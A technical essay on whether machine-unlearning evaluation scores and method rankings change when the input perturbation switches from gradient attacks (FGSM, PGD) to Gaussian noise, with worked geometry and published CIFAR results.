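# Whether machine unlearning evaluation metrics depend on the choice of input perturbation

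## What unlearning metrics measure, and why they use perturbed inputs

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen parts of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law drove much of the field's growth. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is common but still open to debate. Researchers have since proposed unlearning for other purposes, such as removing copyrighted images or mislabelled data.

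Training a model adjusts many shared parameters slightly for every example, so nobody can identify the parameters that hold a particular example. The dependable way to remove one is to train a new model without it, but this takes a lot of computation, especially when many people request removals one after another. Most unlearning methods therefore modify the existing model. Some raise its error on the unwanted examples, some train it briefly on wrong labels for them, and some only continue training on everything else. For deep neural networks, these methods rarely come with a proof that they work, so researchers have to test the result. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), who compared 18 methods in *Deep Unlearn*, list the lack of reliable measures of removal among the field's open problems.

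### Data sets and reference models

The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. Experiments usually involve three models. The original model is trained on all the data. The unlearned model is produced by applying an unlearning method to the original. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because the forget set cannot have influenced the retrained model, most researchers treat that model as the standard an unlearned model should match. It is used mainly in experiments, because an operator who could feasibly retrain would have little need for unlearning.

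In class unlearning, the forget set contains every example of a class, such as all pictures of one person in a face-recognition system. In sample unlearning, it contains only some examples, and others of the same class stay in the retain set. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both cases on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. A model retrained without half of one class's training images still classified about 90.5 percent of the removed images correctly, because it had learned the class from the remaining half. A model retrained without the whole class classified none of the removed images correctly. Zero accuracy on the forget set is therefore the right target in class unlearning, but in sample unlearning it is a sign that the method has removed too much.

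### The usual measures

Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the unlearned model classifies correctly. Retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set, and test accuracy is the same share for images not used in training. Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether an example was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model outputs. Relearning time is how much further training on the forget set a model needs to regain its earlier performance on that set. A very short relearning time suggests that the model still held much of the information.

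Papers measure relearning time in different ways. Hsu and colleagues count the epochs, or full passes through the data, until the model's loss on the forget set comes within 5 percent of the original model's. Earlier work measured it in seconds, according to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026). *Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026), which still relies on this whole set of measures, trains a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five epochs and compares its recovery curve with that of the retrained model.

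Few researchers regard these measures as sufficient. *Learning with Unlearning* warns that a membership attack that does no better than chance does not by itself prove that unlearning succeeded. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise says that no collection of empirical attacks can certify that nothing leaks. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 23 methods in six unlearning scenarios with 11 metrics and concluded that no single metric captures how well a method removes data, how much it preserves and how efficient it is.

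### Why a model can pass and still differ close by

The accuracies and the membership attacks are both limited because evaluators run the model only on the exact images in the data sets. A classifier assigns a class to every possible image, which divides the space of images into regions. Two classifiers can agree on every image in the forget set and still have different boundaries between these regions. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on flower measurements. For one forget sample, the unlearned and retrained models predicted the same class, but the unlearned model correctly classified more of the slightly altered copies of that sample.

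Such differences have a plausible mechanism. A neural network first converts an image into a list of features, and its last layer converts the features into a class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that many methods succeed mainly by disrupting the match between the last layer and the features, while the features still separate the forgotten class from the others. After the Random Label method (training on wrong labels) had removed one CIFAR-10 class, forget accuracy was zero. A new linear classifier trained on the same features reached 92.5 percent on that class, against 94.0 percent for the original model. The retrained model, which had never learned from the class, reached 77.4 percent, so only the excess of about 15 points is evidence that the method left some memory of the class. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, likewise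 warn that evaluations based on a model's outputs can create a false sense of security.

If the information survives and only the last step suppresses the label, a small change to the image may get around the suppression. In *RUB*, Xuan and Li (2025) state as a formal proposition that a model may satisfy the usual conditions on the forget set even though some perturbation, a tiny change added to the input, restores the original output. Hsu and colleagues argue that the unlearned and retrained models will inevitably disagree somewhere near the forget samples. Their proof uses high-dimensional geometry. On a sphere with thousands of dimensions, a region that covers half of the surface is close to nearly every other point, so if two models disagree on a region of that size, almost every image is close to a point where they disagree.

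The theorem assumes that all inputs lie on a sphere and that the models agree on at most half of it. The probability it guarantees falls to zero as the unlearned model becomes statistically identical to the retrained one. The theorem is better evidence that nearby disagreement can occur than of how often it does. Measurements are more useful for estimating frequency. On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues report that more than 7 percent of forget samples showed leftover knowledge under perturbations of about 0.03, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

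One of their cases shows that the standard accuracies may reveal little of this. The researchers used NTK, a method that approximates the network by a linear model, to unlearn 100 images from a reduced version of CIFAR-10. The unlearned model misclassified 7.0 percent of the forget set and the retrained model 8.3 percent, a difference of about one image. Test accuracy was 95.4 percent for the unlearned model and 94.8 percent for the retrained model. Relearning took 4.7 and 3.3 epochs respectively, which if anything favours the unlearned model. But when the researchers added random noise to the forget images, the unlearned model classified them correctly more often than the retrained model did. Membership inference showed some difference between the models, with the attack failing on 16 percent of the forget images for the unlearned model and 27 percent for the retrained model, but these figures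 varied considerably over only three trials.

### Leftover knowledge and collateral damage

Researchers use perturbed inputs to measure two quantities. The first is leftover knowledge, meaning whether the unlearned model still correctly classifies altered forget images that a model retrained without the forget data would get wrong. Hsu and colleagues measure this with a score called residual knowledge, which is a ratio of the two models' success rates and is ideally 1.

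The other quantity is damage to what the model was meant to keep. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) uses the term over-unlearning for cases where a model loses more information than expected. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, argue that in class unlearning this damage is concentrated around the forgotten class, because suppressing a class moves the boundaries next to it. They tested this by removing one CIFAR-10 class and ranking the retained test images by how similar their features were to those of the removed class. The Learn to Unlearn method lowered accuracy from 94.0 to 89.4 percent on all retained test images, and from 77.6 to 64.1 percent on the most similar 10 percent. Random Label lowered accuracy by 2.6 points overall and by 6.2 points on the most similar 10 percent.

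Six of the nine existing methods lost accuracy on the closest tenth, while three gained slightly and the retrained model gained most, reaching 84.1 percent. The gains probably occurred because the original model mistook some of these images for the forgotten class, an error that a model without that class can no longer make. Accuracy near the forgotten class therefore reflects both the damage from unlearning and the removal of these errors. Measuring it also requires retained data, which an auditor may not have. Perturbed forget images can be used instead, because they lie in the same neighbourhood and anyone who holds the forget set can produce them. Ha and colleagues use them to compute a score, OU@ε, which compares the unlearned model's output with the original model's output after deleting the forgotten class from the original's output.

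Damage is therefore measured against the original model, and Ha and colleagues say explicitly that the retrained model is not their norm. They argue that many requests concern behaviour, where the operator wants the model to stop recognising a person or a class and otherwise work as before. Bogen and colleagues give a related reason for caution about retraining as a gold standard: it removes particular examples but cannot guarantee what a model will output afterwards.

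The choice of reference model strongly affects the scores. The retrained model has a residual knowledge of exactly 1 by definition, which is a perfect score. On OU@ε, where lower is better, it scores 0.238 for CIFAR-10, and seven of the nine existing methods do better. A method can therefore rank high on one score and low on the other even if both scores are sound. We can't attribute such a conflict to the perturbation, because the two scores also measure different quantities against different references. A fair test of the perturbation has to keep the quantity and the reference model fixed.

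### One quantity, two probes

Every score of this kind combines a quantity of interest, which is a property of the unlearned model, with a probe, which is the procedure the evaluator chooses for producing test inputs. The probe includes the type of perturbation, its size, and the model used to compute it. Some probes, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), follow the gradient of a loss to find a worst-case change, and others add random Gaussian noise to each pixel. Even a small neighbourhood of an image contains far more points than anyone could test, so each probe covers only part of it, and unlearning methods may behave differently in different parts.

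Suppose a laboratory applies three unlearning methods, A, B and C, to the same original model and measures collateral damage near the forget set, where lower scores are better. It computes the scores with a gradient-based probe and again with random noise. Each method's score under a given probe stays the same across repeated runs.

| Method | Damage, gradient-based probe | Damage, random noise |
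|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 |

All three scores are higher under noise, which would not matter if the methods kept the same order, but A and B trade places. A may preserve the original model's predictions along the gradient, toward the nearest class boundary, and disturb them in most other directions, while B disturbs them by a similar amount everywhere. Both measurements would then be correct, but the statement that A does less damage than B would be correct only if the laboratory also named the probe. The finding that C is the worst of the three is more reliable because it holds under both probes, although it might not hold under a third.

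The question is whether the ranking of unlearning methods changes when only the input perturbation changes. This matters because researchers use such rankings to argue that a new method improves on older ones, and developers may use them to choose a method.

Three published scores are most directly relevant to whether unlearning metrics depend on the choice of perturbation, and all three have results for image classifiers. Ha and colleagues computed OU@ε, a measure of damage, with both PGD and Gaussian noise on the same unlearned models. Hsu and colleagues estimated residual knowledge with Gaussian noise and with two gradient-based attacks. Xuan and Li measured how often a worst-case perturbation brings the forgotten label back.

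## How gradient attacks and random noise explore the surroundings of an image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it can be represented as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Each possible list is a point in a space with d = 3,072 dimensions, and a perturbation is a step from one point to another. Gradient-based methods use a model to choose the step, while Gaussian noise is a random step that doesn't depend on any model.

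### Following the gradient

A gradient-based method needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is poor. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image, usually to raise the loss. The gradient with respect to the image has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value. Each is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. One backward pass through the network computes all of them.

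The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ε the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. If three entries are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.002, and ε is 0.03, the three colour values change by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, so a value that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that results outside the valid range are clipped back into it, and also describes a variant that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign.

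For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change that alters no value by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of the ordinary images and 99 percent of those attacked with ε = 0.25. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the best direction at x may be a poor choice further away.

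Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several shorter steps and computing the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each step follows the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, an operation that returns the image to the allowed region if the step has left it. The whole procedure runs as follows.

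1. Choose a random starting point at which no value differs from the original image by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε away from its original back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε and no random start. The number and size of the steps affect how far PGD moves from the original image. Ha and colleagues used ε = 0.03 and three steps of 0.01 for OU@ε. With these settings, a pixel value that starts 0.02 below its original and rises at every step ends only 0.01 above it. If the gradient's signs never changed, pixel values would end on average three quarters of the way from their originals to the limit ε.

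Because PGD starts at a random point, two runs usually end at different images. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of five images. The final losses were similar, although the end points were about as far apart as random points in the region. The loss along a straight line between two end points was also considerably higher than at a random point. PGD therefore finds points with unusually high loss quite reliably. An unlearning score computed at those points is a different quantity and may vary more between runs.

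### Adding Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise needs no loss, label or model:

x′ = x + σz

The evaluator draws each of the 3,072 entries of z independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so σ sets the typical change to a colour value. With σ = 0.1, about two thirds of the values change by less than 0.1, and the largest change in the image is typically about 0.37.

A single noisy copy carries little information, so evaluators average over many. Hsu and colleagues use 100 for each forget image. Averaging shows how common a behaviour is around the image, but it easily misses rare behaviour. If an unlearned model still recognises 1 percent of noisy copies, there is a 37 percent chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them. A gradient search can find a perturbed image that the model still recognises even if such images are far rarer, provided the gradient leads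 to one.

Goodfellow and colleagues separated the effect of a perturbation's direction from that of its size. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then attacked them with FGSM. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images, and a network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9 percent. A third network, trained on images in which every value had moved up or down by ε at random, misclassified 86.2 percent, even though each change was exactly as large as FGSM's. The researchers explain that random changes with mean zero have, on average, no component along any particular direction, so they rarely produce a difficult image.

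### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A norm expresses the size of a perturbation as one number. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. FGSM and the version of PGD above limit the l∞ norm.

The same limit allows a much larger total change in the l∞ norm than in the l2 norm. If every one of the 3,072 values changes by 0.03, the l∞ norm is 0.03 and the l2 norm is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. An l2 limit of 0.03 would allow an average change of about 0.0005 per value. PGD works with either norm, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general formula. In the l2 version, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, so the values with the largest gradients change most. The projection then shortens the whole perturbation if it exceeds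 the limit.

Gaussian noise has no strict limit in either norm, but its length hardly varies in high dimensions. It is close to σ√d, which is 5.54 for σ = 0.1, with a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Almost all noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell at about that distance from it.

Papers do not always distinguish between these measures. Hsu and colleagues define their noisy images as points within an l2 distance τ of the forget image, but in their experiments they set the noise's standard deviation to τ. On CIFAR-10, this gives the noise an l2 norm of about 55τ.

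### The linear case

The difference between the two perturbations is easiest to calculate for a linear model with two classes. The model computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of 3,072 weights, and chooses the class from the score's sign.

An attacker with an l∞ limit of ε lowers the score as much as possible by moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value, the change in the score is a sum of 3,072 independent random terms that largely cancel. It has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the l2 norm of the weights.

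If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, then ‖w‖₁ is about 2,451s and ‖w‖₂ is about 55.4s. With ε = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, the values in Ha and colleagues' comparison, the attack moves the score by 73.5s, while the noise moves it by a random amount with standard deviation 5.54s. The noise vector is about 3.3 times as long as the attack vector (5.54 against at most 1.66), but the attack's effect on the score is about 13 times the standard deviation of the noise's effect.

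The figure of 13 depends on the weights. It would be 16.6 if all weights had the same absolute value, and 0.3 if only one colour value had a nonzero weight. In a deep network, the gradient at the image takes the place of w, and the calculation is an approximation because the gradient changes as the image is perturbed.

An evaluator who compares an attack with noise "of the same size" has to choose which measure of size to match. The table shows the options for an attack with ε = 0.03 on the model with random weights.

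| What is the same | σ required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation | 0.03 | The attack moves the score by 44 standard deviations of the noise |
| Typical effect on the score | 1.33 | The noise exceeds the whole range of colour values and buries the image |
| Share of images misclassified | Depends on the images | Sometimes no σ is large enough |

The last row follows from symmetry. Noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so it moves a correctly classified image across a flat boundary less than half of the time, however large σ is, whereas a large enough attack always succeeds. No σ makes noise and the attack equivalent in every respect, and a difference between two scores may come from the sizes of the perturbations as well as their type.

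### Distance to the decision boundary

The effect of both kinds of perturbation depends on how close an image is to the decision boundary, the nearest boundary between classes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares two distances to this boundary. The worst-case distance is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The random distance is the length needed to change the label in a randomly chosen direction. The paper proves that the random distance is about √d times the worst-case distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, this is about 55 times. A random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the shortest path, so only about 1/55 of each step leads towards the boundary.

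For linear classifiers, the result holds with high probability over the choice of direction, although the factor can vary widely between directions. For other classifiers, the theorem also requires a nearly flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, their condition requires this radius to be more than 15,000 times the image's distance to the boundary.

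Real networks seem to follow the rule more closely than such a strict condition would suggest. The researchers also considered a mixed case, in which an attacker searches for the shortest perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The predicted distance is √(d/m) times the worst-case distance, so a search in 1 percent of the dimensions should need a perturbation ten times as long. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the measured distance averaged 1.10 times the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For two larger networks on ImageNet, which has much larger images, the average was 1.04 times.

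These measurements stop at 1 percent of the dimensions, about 31 for CIFAR-10, so they support the rule for completely random directions only indirectly. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) supports it more directly. It derives the same √d factor for uniform and Gaussian noise on linear classifiers with random weights, and reports that its bounds accurately predict the robustness of deep image classifiers.

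Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the worst-case distance to the error rate under noise. For a linear model the relation is exact:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and is negative for error rates below one half. If a linear model misclassifies 1 percent of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest misclassified point is at an l2 distance of 0.23 from the image, while the noisy copies are 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. In the model with random weights above, an l∞ attack would need an ε of about 0.005 to reach the boundary, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

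Ford and colleagues tested the formula on neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1 percent of noisy copies were misclassified and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The distances are estimates because PGD may miss the nearest error, and the researchers searched only up to a distance of 1.

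Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which assumes nothing about the model. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies falls in some region, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of that region. They applied this to the region where a classifier is wrong, but it is true of any region, including the one where an unlearned model still gives the forgotten label. If the model gives that label to 1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies are within 0.23 of a point where it does so.

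The inequality implies that a behaviour common under noise is close to most noisy copies, but a behaviour rare under noise may also be close. In one of the researchers' ImageNet examples, a photograph of a panda, 0.1 percent of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula implies a distance of 0.246 for that rate, but a PGD search for the same class found an example at 0.189, and a search that accepted any wrong class found one at 0.024.

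### When the two distances give the same ranking

If every model had a flat boundary near an image, the error rate under noise would depend only on the l2 distance to that boundary. A larger distance would always mean a lower error rate, so an l2 attack and Gaussian noise would rank models identically on that image. The measurements by Fawzi, Ford and their colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are often close to this case.

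Unlearned models probably resemble one another more than the networks in those studies do. In a typical comparison, they share an architecture and start from the same original model, so much of the shape of their decision boundaries should be the same. This suggests that rankings should agree to some extent, but they can still differ for several reasons.

One is the use of different norms. The l2 distance to a flat boundary is the score divided by ‖w‖₂, while the l∞ distance is the score divided by ‖w‖₁. Two linear models can therefore rank in a different order under the two norms, as in this constructed example, where each model gives equal weight to all the values it uses.

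| | Model that uses all 3,072 values | Model that uses 100 values |
|---|---|---|
| l2 distance to the boundary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Noisy copies misclassified at σ = 0.1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Smallest ε for a successful l∞ attack | 0.0036 | 0.0100 |

Although the model that uses all the values is more robust to noise, an l∞ attack with ε = 0.005 changes its prediction but not the other model's. This matters for unlearning because the published comparisons are mostly between l∞ attacks and Gaussian noise.

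Averaging over images can also make noise and attacks rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose half of the forget images lie 0.05 from model A's boundary and the other half lie 2 away, while all of them lie 1 away from model B's boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 makes model A misclassify about 15 percent of the copies and model B almost none. An l2 attack of length 1.2 succeeds on half of the images for model A and on all of them for model B. The order reverses because noise mostly affects the images closest to the boundary, while an attack of fixed size succeeds on every image within its reach.

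Training on perturbed images is another cause, and experiments support it. Ford and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD images with one trained on images with Gaussian noise. Both kinds of training improved robustness to both perturbations, but noise training improved robustness to noise more, and PGD training increased the worst-case distance more. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found on an artificial visual task that gradient searches could produce errors almost everywhere, while ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary between the classes. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of the errors the gradient searches had found.

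The same may happen in unlearning, since some methods use perturbed forget images during the process. Ha and colleagues' own method, Spotter, uses PGD images, so a PGD-based score tests it on the kind of image it used to unlearn. Comparing that score with a noise-based one is a useful check on such a method.

Ford and colleagues report the largest disagreement between gradient attacks and random noise on handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network that kept more than 89 percent accuracy under their strongest attacks. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, Ford and colleagues measured 78.2 percent accuracy for this network and 96.9 percent for an ordinary one. The robust network seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white first. This cancels small changes to every pixel but not large changes to a few, and it makes the decision boundary far from flat. A gradient search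 may also miss errors, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

### What "worst-case" leaves open

Papers often call gradient-based perturbations "worst-case", but two evaluators can both use PGD with the same ε and still carry out different tests.

Gradient attacks may take the gradient from different models. Ha and colleagues compute it on the original model, and Hsu and colleagues compute it on the unlearned model under test. The original model's gradient leads towards the decision boundaries that existed before unlearning, which unlearning may have moved. Goodfellow and colleagues' results on digit networks show how much the choice of model can matter. When the adversarial images were computed on the ordinary network, that network misclassified 89.4 percent of them and the FGSM-trained network misclassified 19.6 percent. When the images were computed on the FGSM-trained network,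 the ordinary network misclassified 40.9 percent and the FGSM-trained network 17.9 percent. The ordinary network did worse both times, but the gap shrank from about 70 points to 23, so a similar change could reverse the ranking of unlearning methods with closer scores.

Attacks can also search in different directions. An untargeted attack moves away from the true label by raising its loss, and a targeted attack does so by lowering the loss for some other label. On the original model, which still recognises the forgotten class, such a search tends to lead towards neighbouring classes, where an evaluator would look for collateral damage. An evaluator looking for leftover knowledge has more reason to search in the opposite direction, for a small change that makes the unlearned model give the true label again. Hsu and colleagues use this kind of search to define the training images for their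 unlearning method, but they measure residual knowledge with targeted attacks.

The source of the gradient also determines whether all methods are tested on the same images. With the original model's gradient, the evaluator can compute one set of images and use it for every method, as with noise. But when the gradient comes from each unlearned model, every method has its own set, and a difference in scores reflects both the models and the images. Hsu and colleagues give the unlearned and retrained models the same perturbed images within each comparison, but they tailor the attack to the unlearned model. It will therefore usually harm that model more and may hide some of its leftover knowledge.

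Finally, evaluators can average the score over the attacked images, as OU@ε does, or search for the images that maximise it. PGD maximises the original model's classification loss, not the difference between outputs that OU@ε measures, so random noise can produce a higher score than the "worst-case" attack. When Ha and colleagues increased ε from 0.01 to 0.5, the scores of the existing methods they tested fell. They suggest that large perturbations carry the images past the boundary and deep into the regions of the retained classes, where unlearning has changed little.

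## An over-unlearning score computed with both perturbations

Ha and colleagues computed OU@ε scores with both PGD and Gaussian noise. Only the test images differ between the two sets of scores, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence on whether the choice of perturbation matters.

### How the score works

A good class-unlearning method should remove one class and leave the model's predictions about the others as they were. The original model's output cannot serve directly as the standard for this, because it still includes the forgotten class. Ha and colleagues therefore use a masked softmax. An ordinary softmax turns a network's final scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The masked version sets the probability of every forgotten class to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

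p̃ₖ = pₖ / (sum of pⱼ over all retained classes j)

Suppose the forgotten class is "deer", and the original model gives an image a probability of 0.98 for deer, 0.015 for cat and 0.005 for dog. After masking, the probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so cat is still three times as likely as dog.

The score is the average difference between this masked output and the unlearned model's output:

OU@ε = average over perturbed forget images x′ of D( p̃(x′; θ), p(x′; θᵤ) )

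Here θ stands for the original model's parameters and θᵤ for the unlearned model's. D can be any measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the experiments it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ)

It is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.693, for distributions with no class in common.

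PGD follows the original model's gradient here, so for each perturbation, all unlearning methods are tested on the same images. This also makes PGD a worst case for the original model's classification, not for the over-unlearning score.

Ha and colleagues' formal definition of OU@ε covers only perturbed images that lie within ε of a forget image and close to the original model's decision boundary, where the score for the true class and the highest other score differ by at most a constant β. To compute OU@ε in practice, they approximate this set with PGD images or noisy ones. PGD pushes images towards the boundary but may carry them well past it, and adding noise does not tend to leave them near it. Both scores therefore approximate the defined quantity, and they may be wrong in different ways.

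Restricting the score to this region assumes that unlearning does most of its damage near the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) gives theoretical support for this in linear regression, where one training example is removed by gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on that example. The expected discrepancy from a retrained model is concentrated on points aligned with the forgotten one, and a second proposition gives a similar result for random labels in logistic regression. In language models, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set lost most after unlearning. However, both works measure closeness between real examples in the model's internal features, while OU@ε uses artificial images that are close to the forget images in pixel values. Their results therefore don't establish whether the score tracks damage to real retained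 images. Comparing the score with accuracy on nearby images can address that question.

### The same model at two test points

A constructed example shows how much the choice of point can matter. At a noisy copy of a deer image, the original model outputs (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) for deer, cat and dog, as above. At a PGD copy of the same image, it outputs (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), because the attack has moved the image into the cat region. Masking gives (0, 0.75, 0.25) at the noisy point and about (0, 0.94, 0.06) at the PGD point. The table shows how three possible models would score against these targets.

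| Model under test | Score at the noisy point | Score at the PGD point |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (0, 0.5, 0.5) at both points | 0.034 | 0.137 |
| Outputs (0, 0.95, 0.05) at both points | 0.042 | less than 0.001 |
| The original model, unchanged | 0.644 | 0.036 |

The first two models have both forgotten deer completely, but their ranking reverses between the columns. At the noisy point, the masked target mildly favors cat, and the model with an even split is slightly closer to it than the near-certain model. At the PGD point, the target puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the near-certain model matches it almost perfectly and the even split is four times as far off as at the noisy point. The noisy point mainly tests whether unlearning preserved the small probabilities the original model gave to other classes while it was still confident of deer, whereas the PGD point tests whether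 unlearning preserved a prediction the original model actually made.

The last row shows a side effect of masking only the original model's output in the formula. A model that has forgotten nothing scores close to the maximum at the noisy point, because it still puts 98 percent of its probability on a class whose target is zero. At the PGD point, the attack has already removed most of that probability, so the same failure adds little to the score. A noise-based score under this formula can therefore partly measure incomplete forgetting, while a PGD-based score does so much less.

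The published numbers may not contain this effect. In their conference slides, Ha and colleagues describe comparing masked distributions before and after unlearning, which suggests that they may mask both outputs. One of their results fits this reading. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a model unlearned with Boundary Expand still classified 8.7 percent of the forget images correctly, yet its noise score was only 0.0043. If the model recognised the same share of noisy copies, the leftover probability alone should have added about 0.02 to 0.06 to the score. The alternative explanation is that the model no longer recognises most of these images once noise is added.

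### The comparison of ten methods

Ha and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier. They removed one randomly chosen class from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, repeated the experiments three times and reported averages. They perturbed the inputs using three-step PGD with ε = 0.03 and noise with σ = 0.1.

Ha and colleagues give the variance of the noise but not the scale on which they add it. Image classifiers usually normalise their inputs by subtracting the average of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If they applied the noise and the attack on the same scale, the noise is about 3.3 times as long as the attack. If they added the noise after normalisation and the attack before it, the noise is a quarter as strong in pixel units and slightly shorter than the attack. Anyone repeating the comparison would first need to check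 the code to see which scales they used.

The methods differ widely in how they work:

- Random Label trains the model on wrong labels for the forget images. SalUn can do the same but changes only the parameters that matter most for those images.
- NegGrad trains the model to do worse on the forget images.
- Boundary Shrink relabels each forget image with the nearest other class, which it finds by an adversarial search.
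- Boundary Expand trains an extra output for the forgotten class and then removes that output.
- Learn to Unlearn trains the model to misclassify the forget images, and uses adversarial images and a penalty on weight changes to protect the rest.
- DELETE trains the model towards the original model's masked output.
- Fisher alters parameters according to how much information they carry about the forget set.
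- UNSC restricts its changes to directions that should leave the retained classes alone.
- Spotter, Ha and colleagues' own method, combines masked training with PGD images.

The first table gives the scores for CIFAR-10, from the lowest PGD score to the highest, and lower is better. The last row is the retrained model, which is a reference and not an unlearning method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, noise |
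|---|---|---|
| Spotter | 0.0228 | 0.0272 |
| Boundary Expand | 0.0958 | 0.0914 |
| DELETE | 0.1216 | 0.1036 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.1435 | 0.1569 |
| Random Label | 0.1561 | 0.2041 |
| UNSC | 0.1575 | 0.1275 |
| SalUn | 0.1664 | 0.1946 |
| Fisher | 0.1747 | 0.1749 |
| NegGrad | 0.3269 | 0.3161 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 0.3390 | 0.3460 |
| Retrained model | 0.2384 | 0.1912 |

The second table does the same for CIFAR-100.

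| Method | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Expand | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Spotter | 0.0314 | 0.0322 |
| Fisher | 0.0491 | 0.0541 |
| UNSC | 0.1789 | 0.2363 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 0.2397 | 0.2815 |
| DELETE | 0.2405 | 0.2982 |
| Random Label | 0.4450 | 0.3747 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.4466 | 0.4176 |
| SalUn | 0.4481 | 0.3791 |
| NegGrad | 0.5309 | 0.5174 |
| Retrained model | 0.2545 | 0.2218 |

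Ha and colleagues describe the trends as "highly consistent", since methods that score high under PGD also score high under noise. They take this as confirmation that the metric is stable, and prefer PGD for their main results because it examines the region near the boundary more precisely.

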